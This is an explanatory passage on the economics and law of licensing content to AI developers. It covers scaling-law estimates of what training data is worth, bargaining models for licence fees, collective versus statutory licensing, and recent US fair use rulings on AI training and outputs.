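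A made-up case shows how scaling laws might be combined with the best mix of training data. A developer has 100 billion tokens of journalism and 900 billion tokens of online comments, and plans a training run of one trillion tokens. It finds that the model works best when 30% of the run is journalism. The run therefore uses each article three times and about three quarters of the comments once. Per token available, journalism is worth nearly four times as much as comments. If scaling laws attribute 30% of the model's value to training data, journalism is credited with 9% of the model's value and comments with 21%.

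Weyl and Castro Fernandez do not explain the economic theory behind that 30% in their summary. One textbook rule pays each input in proportion to what a small increase in it would add. For Chinchilla, 1% more tokens lowers the loss by 0.00046 and 1% more parameters lowers it by 0.00028, so data would get 62% of the credit and model size 38%. This is an illustration, not their calculation. It also overstates data's share, because training on more tokens takes more computing, so some of the 62% should be credited to the chips.

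RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership*, an essay that thanks Weyl for feedback, presents the same method as an answer to the complaint that nobody can price data at scale. A workable scheme only has to divide the money fairly among kinds of contributor, so it doesn't need an exact price for each document. The essay also describes a memo that circulated among Anthropic's leaders in 2021 and later became an exhibit in a lawsuit against the company. The memo's unknown author proposed giving data producers a share of the profits from the models they helped train.

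Mather's percentages apply to revenue, so they would require much larger payments than similar percentages of profit under the memo's scheme. For example, a company that spends $95 to earn $100 would pay $20 for a 20% share of its revenue, but only $1 for a 20% share of its profit.

Mather may have drawn on this research, since both approaches use scaling laws to find a total share. But Guaglione credits the economic model to Mather and doesn't mention Weyl or Castro Fernandez when describing it. The public summaries of Weyl and Castro Fernandez's work contain no percentages, so readers can't use them to trace the 15% or 35% figure.

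### What a mixture reveals about value

An advantage of the proposal is that developers choose mixtures to improve their models, with a lot of money at stake, and until now had no reason to favor or disfavor any particular publisher. Recent research also supports the idea that mixtures affect performance in a regular way. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues extended the Chinchilla formula with a weight for each kind of data in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025). They fitted it to small language models and predicted the loss of models with three and seven billion parameters, trained on mixtures that the small models had not used. For five of the text sources they tested, including books and computer code, the average error was between 0.3% and 2.5%.

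That accuracy is impressive for choosing a data mixture but less so for pricing content. Removing half of Chinchilla's data changes its loss by only 1.8%, so an error of a percent or two can be as large as the contribution a publisher wants to be paid for.

The best mixture also depends on what the developer wants the model to do. Shukor and colleagues choose a target, which may be a kind of text that is not in the training data, and find the weights that minimise the loss on it. A developer who cares most about code will give journalism a smaller weight than one who wants a good general writer. In the more flexible of the paper's two formulas, the best weights also change with model size and training length. A newspaper's relative value could therefore fall from one model to the next even if the newspaper did not change.

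Sources also affect one another, which makes it harder to assign value to each. Hamidieh (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, estimated how much different kinds of data help or hinder each other, and confirmed the estimates by training models on mixtures that the estimates predicted would do well or badly. Suppose that medical journals help a model mainly when it has also been trained on plain-language health articles. The value then comes from the pair, and knowing how much of each the developer used is not enough to divide that value between them.

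Payment would change the mixtures too. A developer billed by the content's weight in the mixture would have a reason to use less of it or underreport it, just as a buyer who pays a royalty per use does. Developers keep their mixtures secret, so a collective would need the right to audit them.

### Better text, repeated text

In the Chinchilla formula, every token counts the same. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, tested this by constructing good, poor and random subsets of several datasets, including ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Models trained on small, good subsets outperformed those trained on large, poor ones at every computing budget. The subsets all had the same balance of categories, so balance can't explain the gap.

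They also found that models trained on random subsets of a given size perform almost identically. But when publishers refuse a licence, the text removed is not a random sample. A developer might lose most of its recent reporting and none of its forum posts. A law that relates loss only to the number of tokens would understate the damage if the missing text was unusually good, and overstate it if the developer had plenty of similar text. These experiments used images, and language may behave somewhat differently, but a page of reporting is still likely to be worth more than a page of spam.

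Research on text supports the same conclusion. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 datasets and found that removing duplicates, filtering out bad pages and having an AI system rewrite text all change how loss responds to scale. The constants in the formula therefore partly reflect how a developer prepares its text, so Mather could not have looked up a single exponent for "content".

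Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of yearly data collections and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from data came from both more writing and better selection, and publishers supplied only the writing. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted, while recent ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use software that predicts which pages will improve a model.

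Patel and Han warn that quality may matter less for very large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. If so, a formula based only on token counts is less wrong for OpenAI and Anthropic than for small developers, and the claim that professional journalism deserves a premium in training is weaker.

Repetition also changes the value of missing text. The table above assumes that a developer with a tenth of the data trains on it once, but the developer could train on it ten times. Bilmes and colleagues describe a scaling law in which the exponent β shrinks with each pass over the data and halves after a set number of passes. With Chinchilla's constants and an assumed halving every four passes, ten passes over the remaining tenth give a loss of about 1.985. Losing the other nine tenths then raises the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.15.

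Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* finds that a model can usefully train on scarce text 15 to 20 times when the developer mixes it with plenty of generic text. A developer who can reuse the text it already has loses less by declining to license more, but a publisher's small archive is worth more per word than its size suggests if the developer wants to train on it 20 times.

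### The fall in loss during 2026

A share calculated from scaling laws changes if those laws change. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a sharp break in the trend in February 2026. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

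The Chinchilla formula with fixed constants would not predict this unless the amount of data or the size of the models suddenly jumped. The content share depends heavily on what changed. If OpenAI found much more good text, content may deserve a larger share than a calculation with older constants would give. But the extra value should be credited to OpenAI's engineers if they found better ways to learn from the same text.

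In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the explanation is mostly that OpenAI was catching up. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in about March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research with far more computing power. This is informed guesswork from public remarks, but it fits the timing, and it does not single out new content as a cause.

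The flat part of the curve is as much of a problem for Mather's method as the steep part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. OpenAI's revenue grew several times over in the same years, and a model that ties revenue to loss would have missed nearly all of that growth.

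The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own computer code, which is weak evidence of how well they predict a newspaper article. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Still, a seller who relies on scaling laws for a three-year projection should at least say whether the constants come from before or after February.

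### Whether a training law can price grounding

The licence Yahoo bought covers an AI search engine, and the Chinchilla formula has a more basic defect for that use, since it has no term for retrieved pages. Fetching tonight's election results changes neither D nor N, so the formula assigns them no value.

Loss is also an average over a very large amount of text, so a model can have a very low loss and still get the winning candidate's name wrong. The name is only a few tokens, but those are the only tokens that matter to a customer who asked about the election.

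Age also matters more in grounding than in training, where an old token counts as much as a new one. A news story can lose most of its value for grounding overnight. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) describes a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what readers had clicked. The experiment concerned data about readers rather than articles, but the author concludes more generally that AI needs a continuous flow of new content. A recipe keeps its value for much longer than a news story, and either could be the only good source for some question.

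An AI company could better estimate the value of content used for grounding by testing the product directly. It could take a sample of real questions, answer each one with and without the licensed pages while keeping free sources available, and ask users which answers they would pay for. Suppose that licensed pages matter for 20% of questions, and that those answers lose half their value without them. The content then accounts for 10% of the product's usefulness. If the loss per answer is the same, a news search tool where the pages matter for 80% of questions would get 40% of its usefulness from the content, and a coding assistant where they matter for 2% would get 1%. These invented numbers show how a single percentage of company revenue could be too low for one product and far too high for another.

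The Scholarly Kitchen's *AI Isn't Going to Pay for Content* (2026) similarly argues for pricing content by what it contributes when a model answers a question. It argues that better sources improve answers, and better answers bring in the use and subscriptions that pay for the sources. Buyers seem to be moving in this direction. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, finds that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

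Mather could reply that a system can make sense of a fetched page only because it learned to read from billions of others, and that a licence might cover both training and grounding, as RSL's sample terms do. That would justify payment for both. But adding a training share to a grounding share would charge the AI company twice for some of the same value. A model that learned a casserole recipe in training doesn't need to fetch it, and a model that can always fetch the recipe loses little by never having learned it.

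## Why the price of content can differ from its value

An AI company and a group of publishers could agree on how much the publishers' content adds to the company's revenue and still have to bargain over the price. Each side compares the proposed deal with what it would have without one, so the most the AI company would pay is the difference between its earnings with the licence and without it. The publishers also have a minimum price, because they may lose readers to an AI product that uses their content.

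### A bargain with and without free scraping

Suppose an AI answer tool earns $100 million a year with the publishers' content and $70 million without it, and extra customers cost nothing to serve. The tool's answers keep some readers away from the publishers' sites, which costs the publishers $6 million in advertising. The two sides settle halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the least the publishers would accept, which is a common assumption in economic models of bargaining.

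If the company can copy the pages without paying, the publishers gain very little by refusing to sell. Scraped copies are slightly less reliable than licensed ones, so the tool would earn only $96 million without a licence, and the company will pay at most $4 million for one. The publishers lose the $6 million in advertising whether they sign or not, so they would accept any fee above zero. The fee is $2 million, which leaves the publishers $4 million worse off than if the tool did not exist.

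Now suppose the company cannot use the pages without a licence. Its revenue would drop to $70 million without one, so it will pay up to $30 million. The publishers can keep their $6 million by refusing, so they want at least that much. The fee is $18 million, halfway between the two. The content still contributes 30% of revenue, but the fee has risen from 2% of revenue to 18%.

Most real negotiations are somewhere in between. The company might think there is a 25% chance that a court will reject its fair use defence and order it to pay the publishers $40 million for a year's copying. Scraping then has an expected cost of $10 million. If the publishers make the same estimate, suing is worth an expected $10 million to them. The most the company will pay and the least the publishers will accept therefore both rise by $10 million, and so does the fee.

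The publishers' outside option can also get worse, because a site that blocks Google's AI may become harder to find in search. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* also describes this problem. If refusing a licence cost the publishers in the example $10 million through lost search visitors, they would rather give the content away than refuse.

| Situation | Most the buyer would pay | Least the publishers would accept | Fee |
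|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping is free | $4 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Scraping carries $10 million in expected damages | $14 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| No use without a licence | $30 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| No use without a licence, but refusal costs $10 million in search visitors | $30 million | −$4 million | $13 million |

Only one of these fees falls within Mather's 15% to 35% of revenue. Padilla and Prasad, economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon who have worked on patent disputes in the phone industry, make the same point without numbers in *Demystifying licensing debates*. They write that if a user already benefits from someone's work while negotiating, the user's only incentive is to pay as little as possible.

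### One publisher and a collective of ten

Suppose the content in the example comes from ten similar publishers, and the company cannot use any of it without a licence. For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the lost readers. If any one publisher refuses, the tool still earns $99.8 million using content from the other nine, so that publisher can get only $100,000. Ten separate deals bring in $1 million. If the ten bargain as a group, the company stands to lose $30 million and pays $15 million.

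Competition authorities may object to this increase. Padilla and Prasad explain that pools of phone patents can lower prices, because a manufacturer needs every patent in a standard and separate owners would together charge more than a single owner would. But news publishers are mostly substitutes for one another, and pooling substitutes raises the price. The International Center for Law & Economics cites competition experts who warn that forcing all owners into one pool might create a monopoly.

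The ILC avoids some of that danger by letting members sign their own deals and leave from one month to the next, but this also lets the buyer divide them. In the example, each member's share of the $15 million is $1.5 million. The company could offer three members $2 million each. With their content alone the tool earns $94 million, so the other seven can bargain over only $6 million and receive $3 million between them, or about $430,000 each. The company then spends $9 million instead of $15 million, and any member who expects this has a reason to be among the first three to sign.

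Side deals take time to negotiate, so a buyer would probably approach only large publishers. Padilla and Prasad expect large owners to prefer side deals, because they can get terms that suit them without excessive negotiating costs, and small owners to pool their rights, because buyers would otherwise ignore them. A collective could therefore have thousands of members and still lack the few whose absence an AI company would notice. Publishers outside the ILC also weaken it if they let AI companies use their pages for free, because those pages become part of every buyer's outside option.

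A collective can also counter the power that buyers have when there are very few of them. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI company that buys from many creators. Creators can make their works answer users' questions more accurately by putting in more effort, and the company sets a price for each creator's effort. To get a little more effort, it has to pay that creator a higher price for all of it, so it buys less effort than would be best for society.

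In this model, a fully original creator puts in only half the socially best effort, while imitators in a very large and uniform crowd put in about 79% of theirs. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". This does not mean that imitators earn more, because each percentage is relative to the socially best effort for that creator, which is low for someone who repeats others.

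Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays each according to their contribution, through a fixed sum and a payment that depends on effort. This restores the best level of effort, but only if the intermediary has full information and acts faithfully for its members. The ILC's retrieval records fall well short of full information. Dai and colleagues present the proposal as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

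### What a buyer could use instead

Even a united collective can't charge more than the cost of the next best source. The cheapest substitute is public-domain text, but there is not much of it because copyright typically lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) gives an example from images. A community project to collect only public-domain pictures found 12.4 million with captions, while a comparable collection from the open web has 5 billion, about 400 times as many. Old books can teach a model grammar and much history, but they can't help it answer a question about this week's election.

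Developers can also train on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Peukert doubts that this can replace human work, because a model can only recombine its training data, and he cites evidence that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on model output. More careful uses may still be useful. The scaling law research found that using AI to rewrite existing text changes how much a model learns from it, so a developer that owns a lot of text may need to buy less. Synthetic data still can't supply new facts about recent events, such as match results.

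Commissioned data, by contrast, can be as new and specific as the buyer likes, but it is expensive in bulk. Commissioning 1% as much text as Meta used for Llama 3 would mean buying 150 billion tokens, or roughly 110 billion words, which would cost $11 billion at ten cents a word. Commissioning makes more sense for small, specialised collections. Peukert cites a study of 310 models that developers had adapted with small curated datasets. Most of the models beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. An AI company might therefore hire a dozen accountants instead of licensing a publisher's tax guides.

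For news, the most important substitute is another report of the same fact. Copyright doesn't cover facts such as an election result, so a collective that includes the first agency to announce the result has an advantage only until an outside outlet repeats it. An eyewitness account or an investigation is harder to replace. Some books are also harder to replace. Peukert describes research in which language models gave better answers about copyrighted books in their training data than about those that weren't.

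A buyer can also wait. Peukert estimates that training data for language models loses half its value in three to five years, so if publishers withheld their archives, an AI company could rely on its existing models for years before the loss became serious. Users of an answer tool, however, might notice within a day if publishers withheld current news. A collective therefore probably has more bargaining power over grounding than over training, even if training accounts for more of a model's value.

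### Peukert's case for a statutory licence

In the examples so far, the buyer and seller set the price. Peukert, who teaches at the University of Lausanne, argues in his study for the European Parliament that a public authority should set it. He thinks the purpose of payment is to ensure that people keep producing new work. Paying for works that already exist cannot increase their number, so he asks what fee would bring enough new work to keep AI useful, and who would bear the cost.

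In his model, the value of AI to users depends on how much of the existing stock of works developers can use and on whether new works arrive fast enough to replace what goes out of date:

A = σ^γ × D_S × μ^m

D_S is the stock of works, and σ is the share that developers can use. The exponent γ makes gaps in coverage matter more. μ is the ratio of the flow of new works to the flow needed to offset obsolescence, capped at 1. The exponent m sets how much users care about freshness. AI companies pay a percentage of their sales into a royalty pool. Once the pool pays for enough new work to bring μ up to 1, a higher royalty only raises prices and administrative costs, so the best royalty is the lowest one that brings μ to 1.

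To put numbers on this, Peukert uses survey experiments in which Americans said how much money they would want in return for giving up AI. Their answers imply that users get a benefit of about $97 billion a year beyond what they pay, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue. For his own calibration, he assumes only about $2.25 billion in U.S. sales, based on OpenAI's revenue and market share. He also assumes that creators produce 21% less when AI companies use their work without payment, based on uploads to the photo site Unsplash. He sets administrative costs at 10% of royalties, close to the average at 19 European collecting societies.

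Under a statutory licence at the best rate, total benefits are $98.8 billion a year. Users receive $96.7 billion of that and AI companies $2.3 billion. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, which almost exactly covers the cost of the extra work, so they gain only $3 million. The total is $84.6 billion under negotiated licences with equal bargaining power, $79.8 billion under free use, and $73.9 billion under free use with a right to opt out. The opt-out total is lowest because opting out removes works from use without funding new ones.

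Peukert calls the best fee modest, which it is next to the benefit to users. As a percentage of revenue it is very large. Administration costs $243 million in this case, which at 10% implies royalties of about $2.4 billion, while AI companies keep $2.3 billion. The royalty is therefore about half of sales. The same arithmetic gives about 97% for the negotiated licences, where creators gain $32.2 billion. (These rates are calculations from his published totals.)

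The percentages are high because AI companies in the model charge only a small fraction of what users would pay. They can therefore pass nearly all of a royalty on to users while losing few of them, and their sales roughly double under the statutory licence. If AI companies already charged more, the same amount would be a smaller share of revenue. For example, $2.4 billion is about 5% of $50 billion in sales. Peukert's fee depends on what it costs to sustain new work, so his model gives little support for keeping the percentage fixed as revenue grows.

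The cost of new work is also the weakest number in the model. Peukert takes it from an estimate of the fixed cost of producing a song in 2011, and he bases the fall in output on photographs. Neither is a good guide to what it costs to keep a reporter at a town council. He stresses that the results illustrate the mechanism and are not policy advice. A fee slightly too high does little harm, while a fee slightly too low directly reduces new work, so an authority should err on the high side. This conclusion depends less on the exact numbers.

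### The record industry's case for the market

Prasad and Padilla (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about who should set the price. In *Generative AI Models at the Gate*, a paper commissioned by IFPI, the international federation of the recorded music industry, they recommend voluntary licences that each owner negotiates separately and may refuse. Like Peukert, they want payment to encourage future work, and they argue that owners who cannot refuse will receive too little to justify investing in it.

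In their article on licensing disputes, Padilla and Prasad compare AI developers with phone makers. A phone maker that has adopted the 5G standard can't avoid the patents in it, so the patent owners could demand almost anything, and regulators have grounds to require a licence on reasonable terms. AI developers, they argue, can turn to other content or do without copyrighted material. They conclude that a content owner can't charge more than its content is worth, and that a compulsory licence would weaken sellers who already face some of the largest companies in the world.

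By this argument, if developers can easily walk away, regulators don't need to restrain owners, but owners also can't expect a price as high as 35% of revenue. The argument fits the IFPI's members better than most publishers, since a few record companies own catalogues large enough to negotiate alone. A local newspaper gains little from the right to refuse if no AI company would have approached it. Padilla and Prasad answer that small owners will join a collective voluntarily, which makes the ILC closer to their preferred arrangement than to Peukert's.

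Peukert objects to the general argument on the grounds that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the harm to everyone who uses AI. In his model, total benefits are $35 billion lower when owners have all the bargaining power than under a statutory licence. But that loss comes from very high royalties, and few sellers in today's market have enough power to impose them. His other objection, the cost of finding and negotiating with millions of owners, is stronger.

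Lawmakers have so far tended to favour voluntary licensing. According to AGORA's summary, *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office prefers it and suggests considering extended collective licensing where it proves unworkable. An extended licence also covers owners who have not joined the collective, usually unless they opt out. Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework* notes that Peukert largely bypasses the question of whether EU law would allow his scheme. A reader commented below the article that the Parliament had since backed voluntary licensing with 460 of 610 votes.

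### When payment increases displacement

Peukert and the two consultants all expect payment to keep creators working, but it may also change whom they work for. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026), published three days after the Mather estimate, shows how payment can make creators lose their customers even as it leaves them better off.

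In one model, a platform like Shutterstock sells creators' pictures and also offers an AI image generator trained on them. Two creators, one better than the other, each incur a cost to stay on the platform. The platform sets one price for creators' work and another for AI images. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her, and the AI earns nothing without data from at least one creator.

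If the platform doesn't pay for training data, the weaker creator stays only while she sells enough pictures to cover her costs. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' pictures low enough for people to keep buying them. If it has to share AI revenue with her, she stays even when nobody buys her work, so the platform raises the price of creators' pictures and moves customers to the AI. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases.

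In one of the paper's illustrative examples, AI has about 60% of the market when creators are not compensated and 92.5% when they are. With compensation, the weaker creator's sales fall from about 5% of the market to nothing, but her income before costs rises roughly fifteenfold because she receives part of the AI revenue. The better creator also earns more. Consumers are worse off because they either pay more for human work or switch to AI images priced at exactly what those images are worth to them. The total benefit still rises because the AI can match each customer's taste.

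This theoretical result depends on the creator's ability to withdraw her data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it may weaken if the platform has permanent rights to work it already holds. When the AI takes a lot of effort to prompt, the weaker creator can get some of her customers back. If payment depends on how much each creator's data improves the AI, a creator whose data adds very little may not earn enough to stay.

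The model also fits stock photography better than news, since OpenAI does not set the price of a newspaper subscription. But a publisher that blocks AI crawlers to protect its readership might stop blocking them once it receives a licence fee, and then lose readers to AI answers even if its income rises. A collective that measures its success only in licence fees would not notice this loss, though an advertiser or a local politician might.

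### Fees and new AI companies

Another objection to licensing is that only the largest AI companies could afford it. Peukert makes this argument in a 2025 essay on competition, writing that large agreements need specialised staff to negotiate and audit them, and that an exclusive contract can keep decades of news reporting from every rival. Prasad and Padilla acknowledge the fear that start-ups would be shut out, but do not consider it a good reason to weaken owners' rights.

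How heavily a licence fee weighs on companies of different sizes depends largely on its form. A fixed payment of $10 million is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $20 million. At 10% of revenue, the larger company would pay $1 billion and the smaller one $2 million. A standard licence from a collective also spares a start-up thousands of negotiations, and since the ILC's members can sell to anyone, one buyer's licence does not stop another company from licensing the same content.

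A revenue share can still be hard on a small company, which has to pay it even while making a loss. Leeds expected the collective's pricing to include minimum payments, which would bring back part of the fixed cost. With a 10% rate and a $1 million minimum, a start-up with $2 million in revenue would pay half of it.

Established companies can also manage better without a licence, because they trained their present models on years of free text. Suppose such a company earns $100 million with a licence and $90 million without one, while a new company earns $10 million with it and $5 million without it. If each company splits its gain from the licence equally with the content owners, the established company pays $5 million, or 5% of its revenue, and the new one pays $2.5 million, or 25%. Charging every company the same percentage of revenue would prevent this difference, and a percentage that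 rises with revenue, which Leeds may have been describing, would favour the newcomer. Peukert proposes a blanket licence with a regulated fee, under which larger companies pay a greater share of the total.

Publishers have their own reason to want new AI companies to survive. Peukert expects that if some leave the market, those that remain will pay less for content, and a collective with only two or three possible customers can't easily do without any of them.

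## Whether AI companies are legally obliged to pay

In the bargaining example, an AI company paid $2 million for content it could copy freely and $18 million for the same content when it needed a licence. In the United States, fair use largely determines whether a company needs a licence.

Courts weigh four factors in a fair use defence: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's value or potential market. Under the first factor, courts favour a transformative use, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The first and fourth factors mattered most in two leading 2025 decisions on AI training, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

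Judges apply the fair use factors to each use separately. A company might lawfully train on an article but infringe its copyright by downloading the article from a pirate site or reproducing most of it in an answer.

### Lost licence fees and circular reasoning

If publishers sell licences for AI training, a court could count the fee they lose when a company trains without one as market harm under the fourth fair use factor. But the company owes a fee only if its use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. If a lost fee counted as harm regardless, a book publisher could make reviewers' quotations unlawful by offering to sell permission to quote.

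American courts have accepted this argument within limits. In 1994 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. The Copyright Clearance Center already sold licences for such copying, so the court counted the lost fees against Texaco. It recognised that this reasoning could be circular and said that only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets should count. In 2006, in a case about concert posters reprinted in a book on the Grateful Dead, the same court held that copyright owners can't claim lost fees for a transformative use.

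Both decisions bind the trial court that is hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times wants the court to follow higher-court precedents like these rather than recent rulings by other trial judges, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Together, the two decisions make the fourth factor depend heavily on the first. If training is transformative, lost training fees probably don't count, however many licences the ILC sells, but if it isn't, a working collective makes market harm much easier to prove.

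Trial judges have disagreed about how this applies to AI. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a legal search start-up that had used material from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database to train its software. Bibas wrote that the effect on a potential market for training data "is enough" (quoted in Sag, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, 2025). Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that ROSS had the burden of showing that no such market might exist, and had not done so. Bibas counted this market even though Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a licence. Four months later, the judges in two California cases about books refused to count lost fees from licensing the books for training.

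The ILC's agreement with Yahoo is better evidence of a market for grounding than of one for training. A signed licence also doesn't prove that the buyer needed permission, because the buyer may have been paying for reliable access or to avoid a lawsuit.

### Training

In the first of the California cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was highly transformative and was fair use. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but reluctantly. He thought that AI models could flood the market with competing books even if none of them copied an author's words, and that most developers would therefore have to pay. But the plaintiffs had barely argued this point. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the decision as saying that training is usually not fair use, but that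 Meta won because of the plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the ruling against ROSS. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train ROSS's software. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write. ROSS advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. The court held that this was not fair use because ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

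OpenAI can argue that its products are different because ROSS's software wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing opinions. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning on generative AI very soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A product trained on news and sold to answer questions about news looks more like ROSS's software than a general-purpose assistant does.

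Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the ruling's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The same appeals court had sided with a copier in April, when it found that a website's verbatim copies of building codes were probably fair use. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, that decision depended on the owner's failure to prove that the website had taken its market.

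The trial judges' rulings so far favour developers who train generative models on lawfully obtained text. This is a serious problem for an estimate based on scaling laws, which measure the value of training data. If the rulings stand, a developer would owe nothing for training on such text, even if it accounted for 35% of the model's value.

A final answer may also come too late for a three-year projection. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and more than six years later the appeals court had resolved only part of the case. In the case the Times filed in December 2023, the last written arguments on fair use were due on 6 November 2026 and no hearing date had been set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

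### Pirated and paywalled copies

Judge Alsup considered how Anthropic got the books separately from whether it could train on them. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and kept them as a general library, and he did not accept this as fair use. The company then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, which The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’* calls the largest known copyright payout in U.S. history.

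This part of the ruling gives developers a reason to buy books, but not necessarily to license them. Anthropic had also bought and scanned printed books, and the judge accepted that. A developer who follows his reasoning would buy one copy of each book, which would cost far less than paying a percentage of its revenue.

Most news articles are on the open web, so developers rarely need a pirate site to get them. A closer parallel to using a pirate site is copying an article from behind a paywall. In September 2026 the court in the Times's case unsealed internal emails and other evidence. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, expect this evidence to strengthen publishers in licensing talks, though no ruling in the case goes as far as their headline. OpenAI maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it trains its models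 on publicly available data.

If the Times proves that OpenAI got around its paywall, Alsup's approach suggests that the company would be liable for how it obtained the articles but not for training on them. Another judge might count the unlawful access against the training too. Getting around a paywall can also break a 1998 law against circumventing access controls. Either way, the ruling would help publishers with paywalls much more than the ILC members whose pages are free to read.

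### Retrieved and reproduced text

The courts in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and the ROSS case did not decide whether an AI company may fetch a publisher's page and base an answer on it. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had not complained about the model's outputs, and ROSS's software retrieved court opinions, which are not protected by copyright.

Publishers have a stronger argument about AI answers than about training. A news article and an AI answer about the same event both exist to tell a reader what happened, so the use is less transformative, and the answer may replace a visit to the publisher's site. But if Scout reports only that a candidate leads by three points, its answer uses nothing the Associated Press owns, though the system may have copied the page to produce it. A detailed retelling of an investigation in the reporter's own phrases is much riskier.

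The main precedent is the Second Circuit's 2015 decision that Google could scan whole books, make them searchable and show short snippets. The court emphasised that Google had designed the snippets so that they could not substitute for the book. An AI company that relies on this case has to explain why its answers are not substitutes for articles.

The unsealed evidence makes that explanation harder to defend. Davies and Guaglione quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. A Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web. Microsoft also found that click-through rates to the Times and Daily News sites were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from Bing search.

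Those percentages compare two products and do not count lost visits. Some people who ask Copilot a question would never have opened a newspaper's site. And if the chatbot gave only bare facts to someone who would have visited, the lost visit is not a harm under copyright law. The Times still has to connect its losses to the copying of its wording.

A lawsuit over song lyrics may produce an earlier ruling on outputs. In March, Universal and other music publishers asked a California court to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic argues that training is fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing in October, Judge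 Eumi Lee seemed open to the fair use defence for training and thought that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

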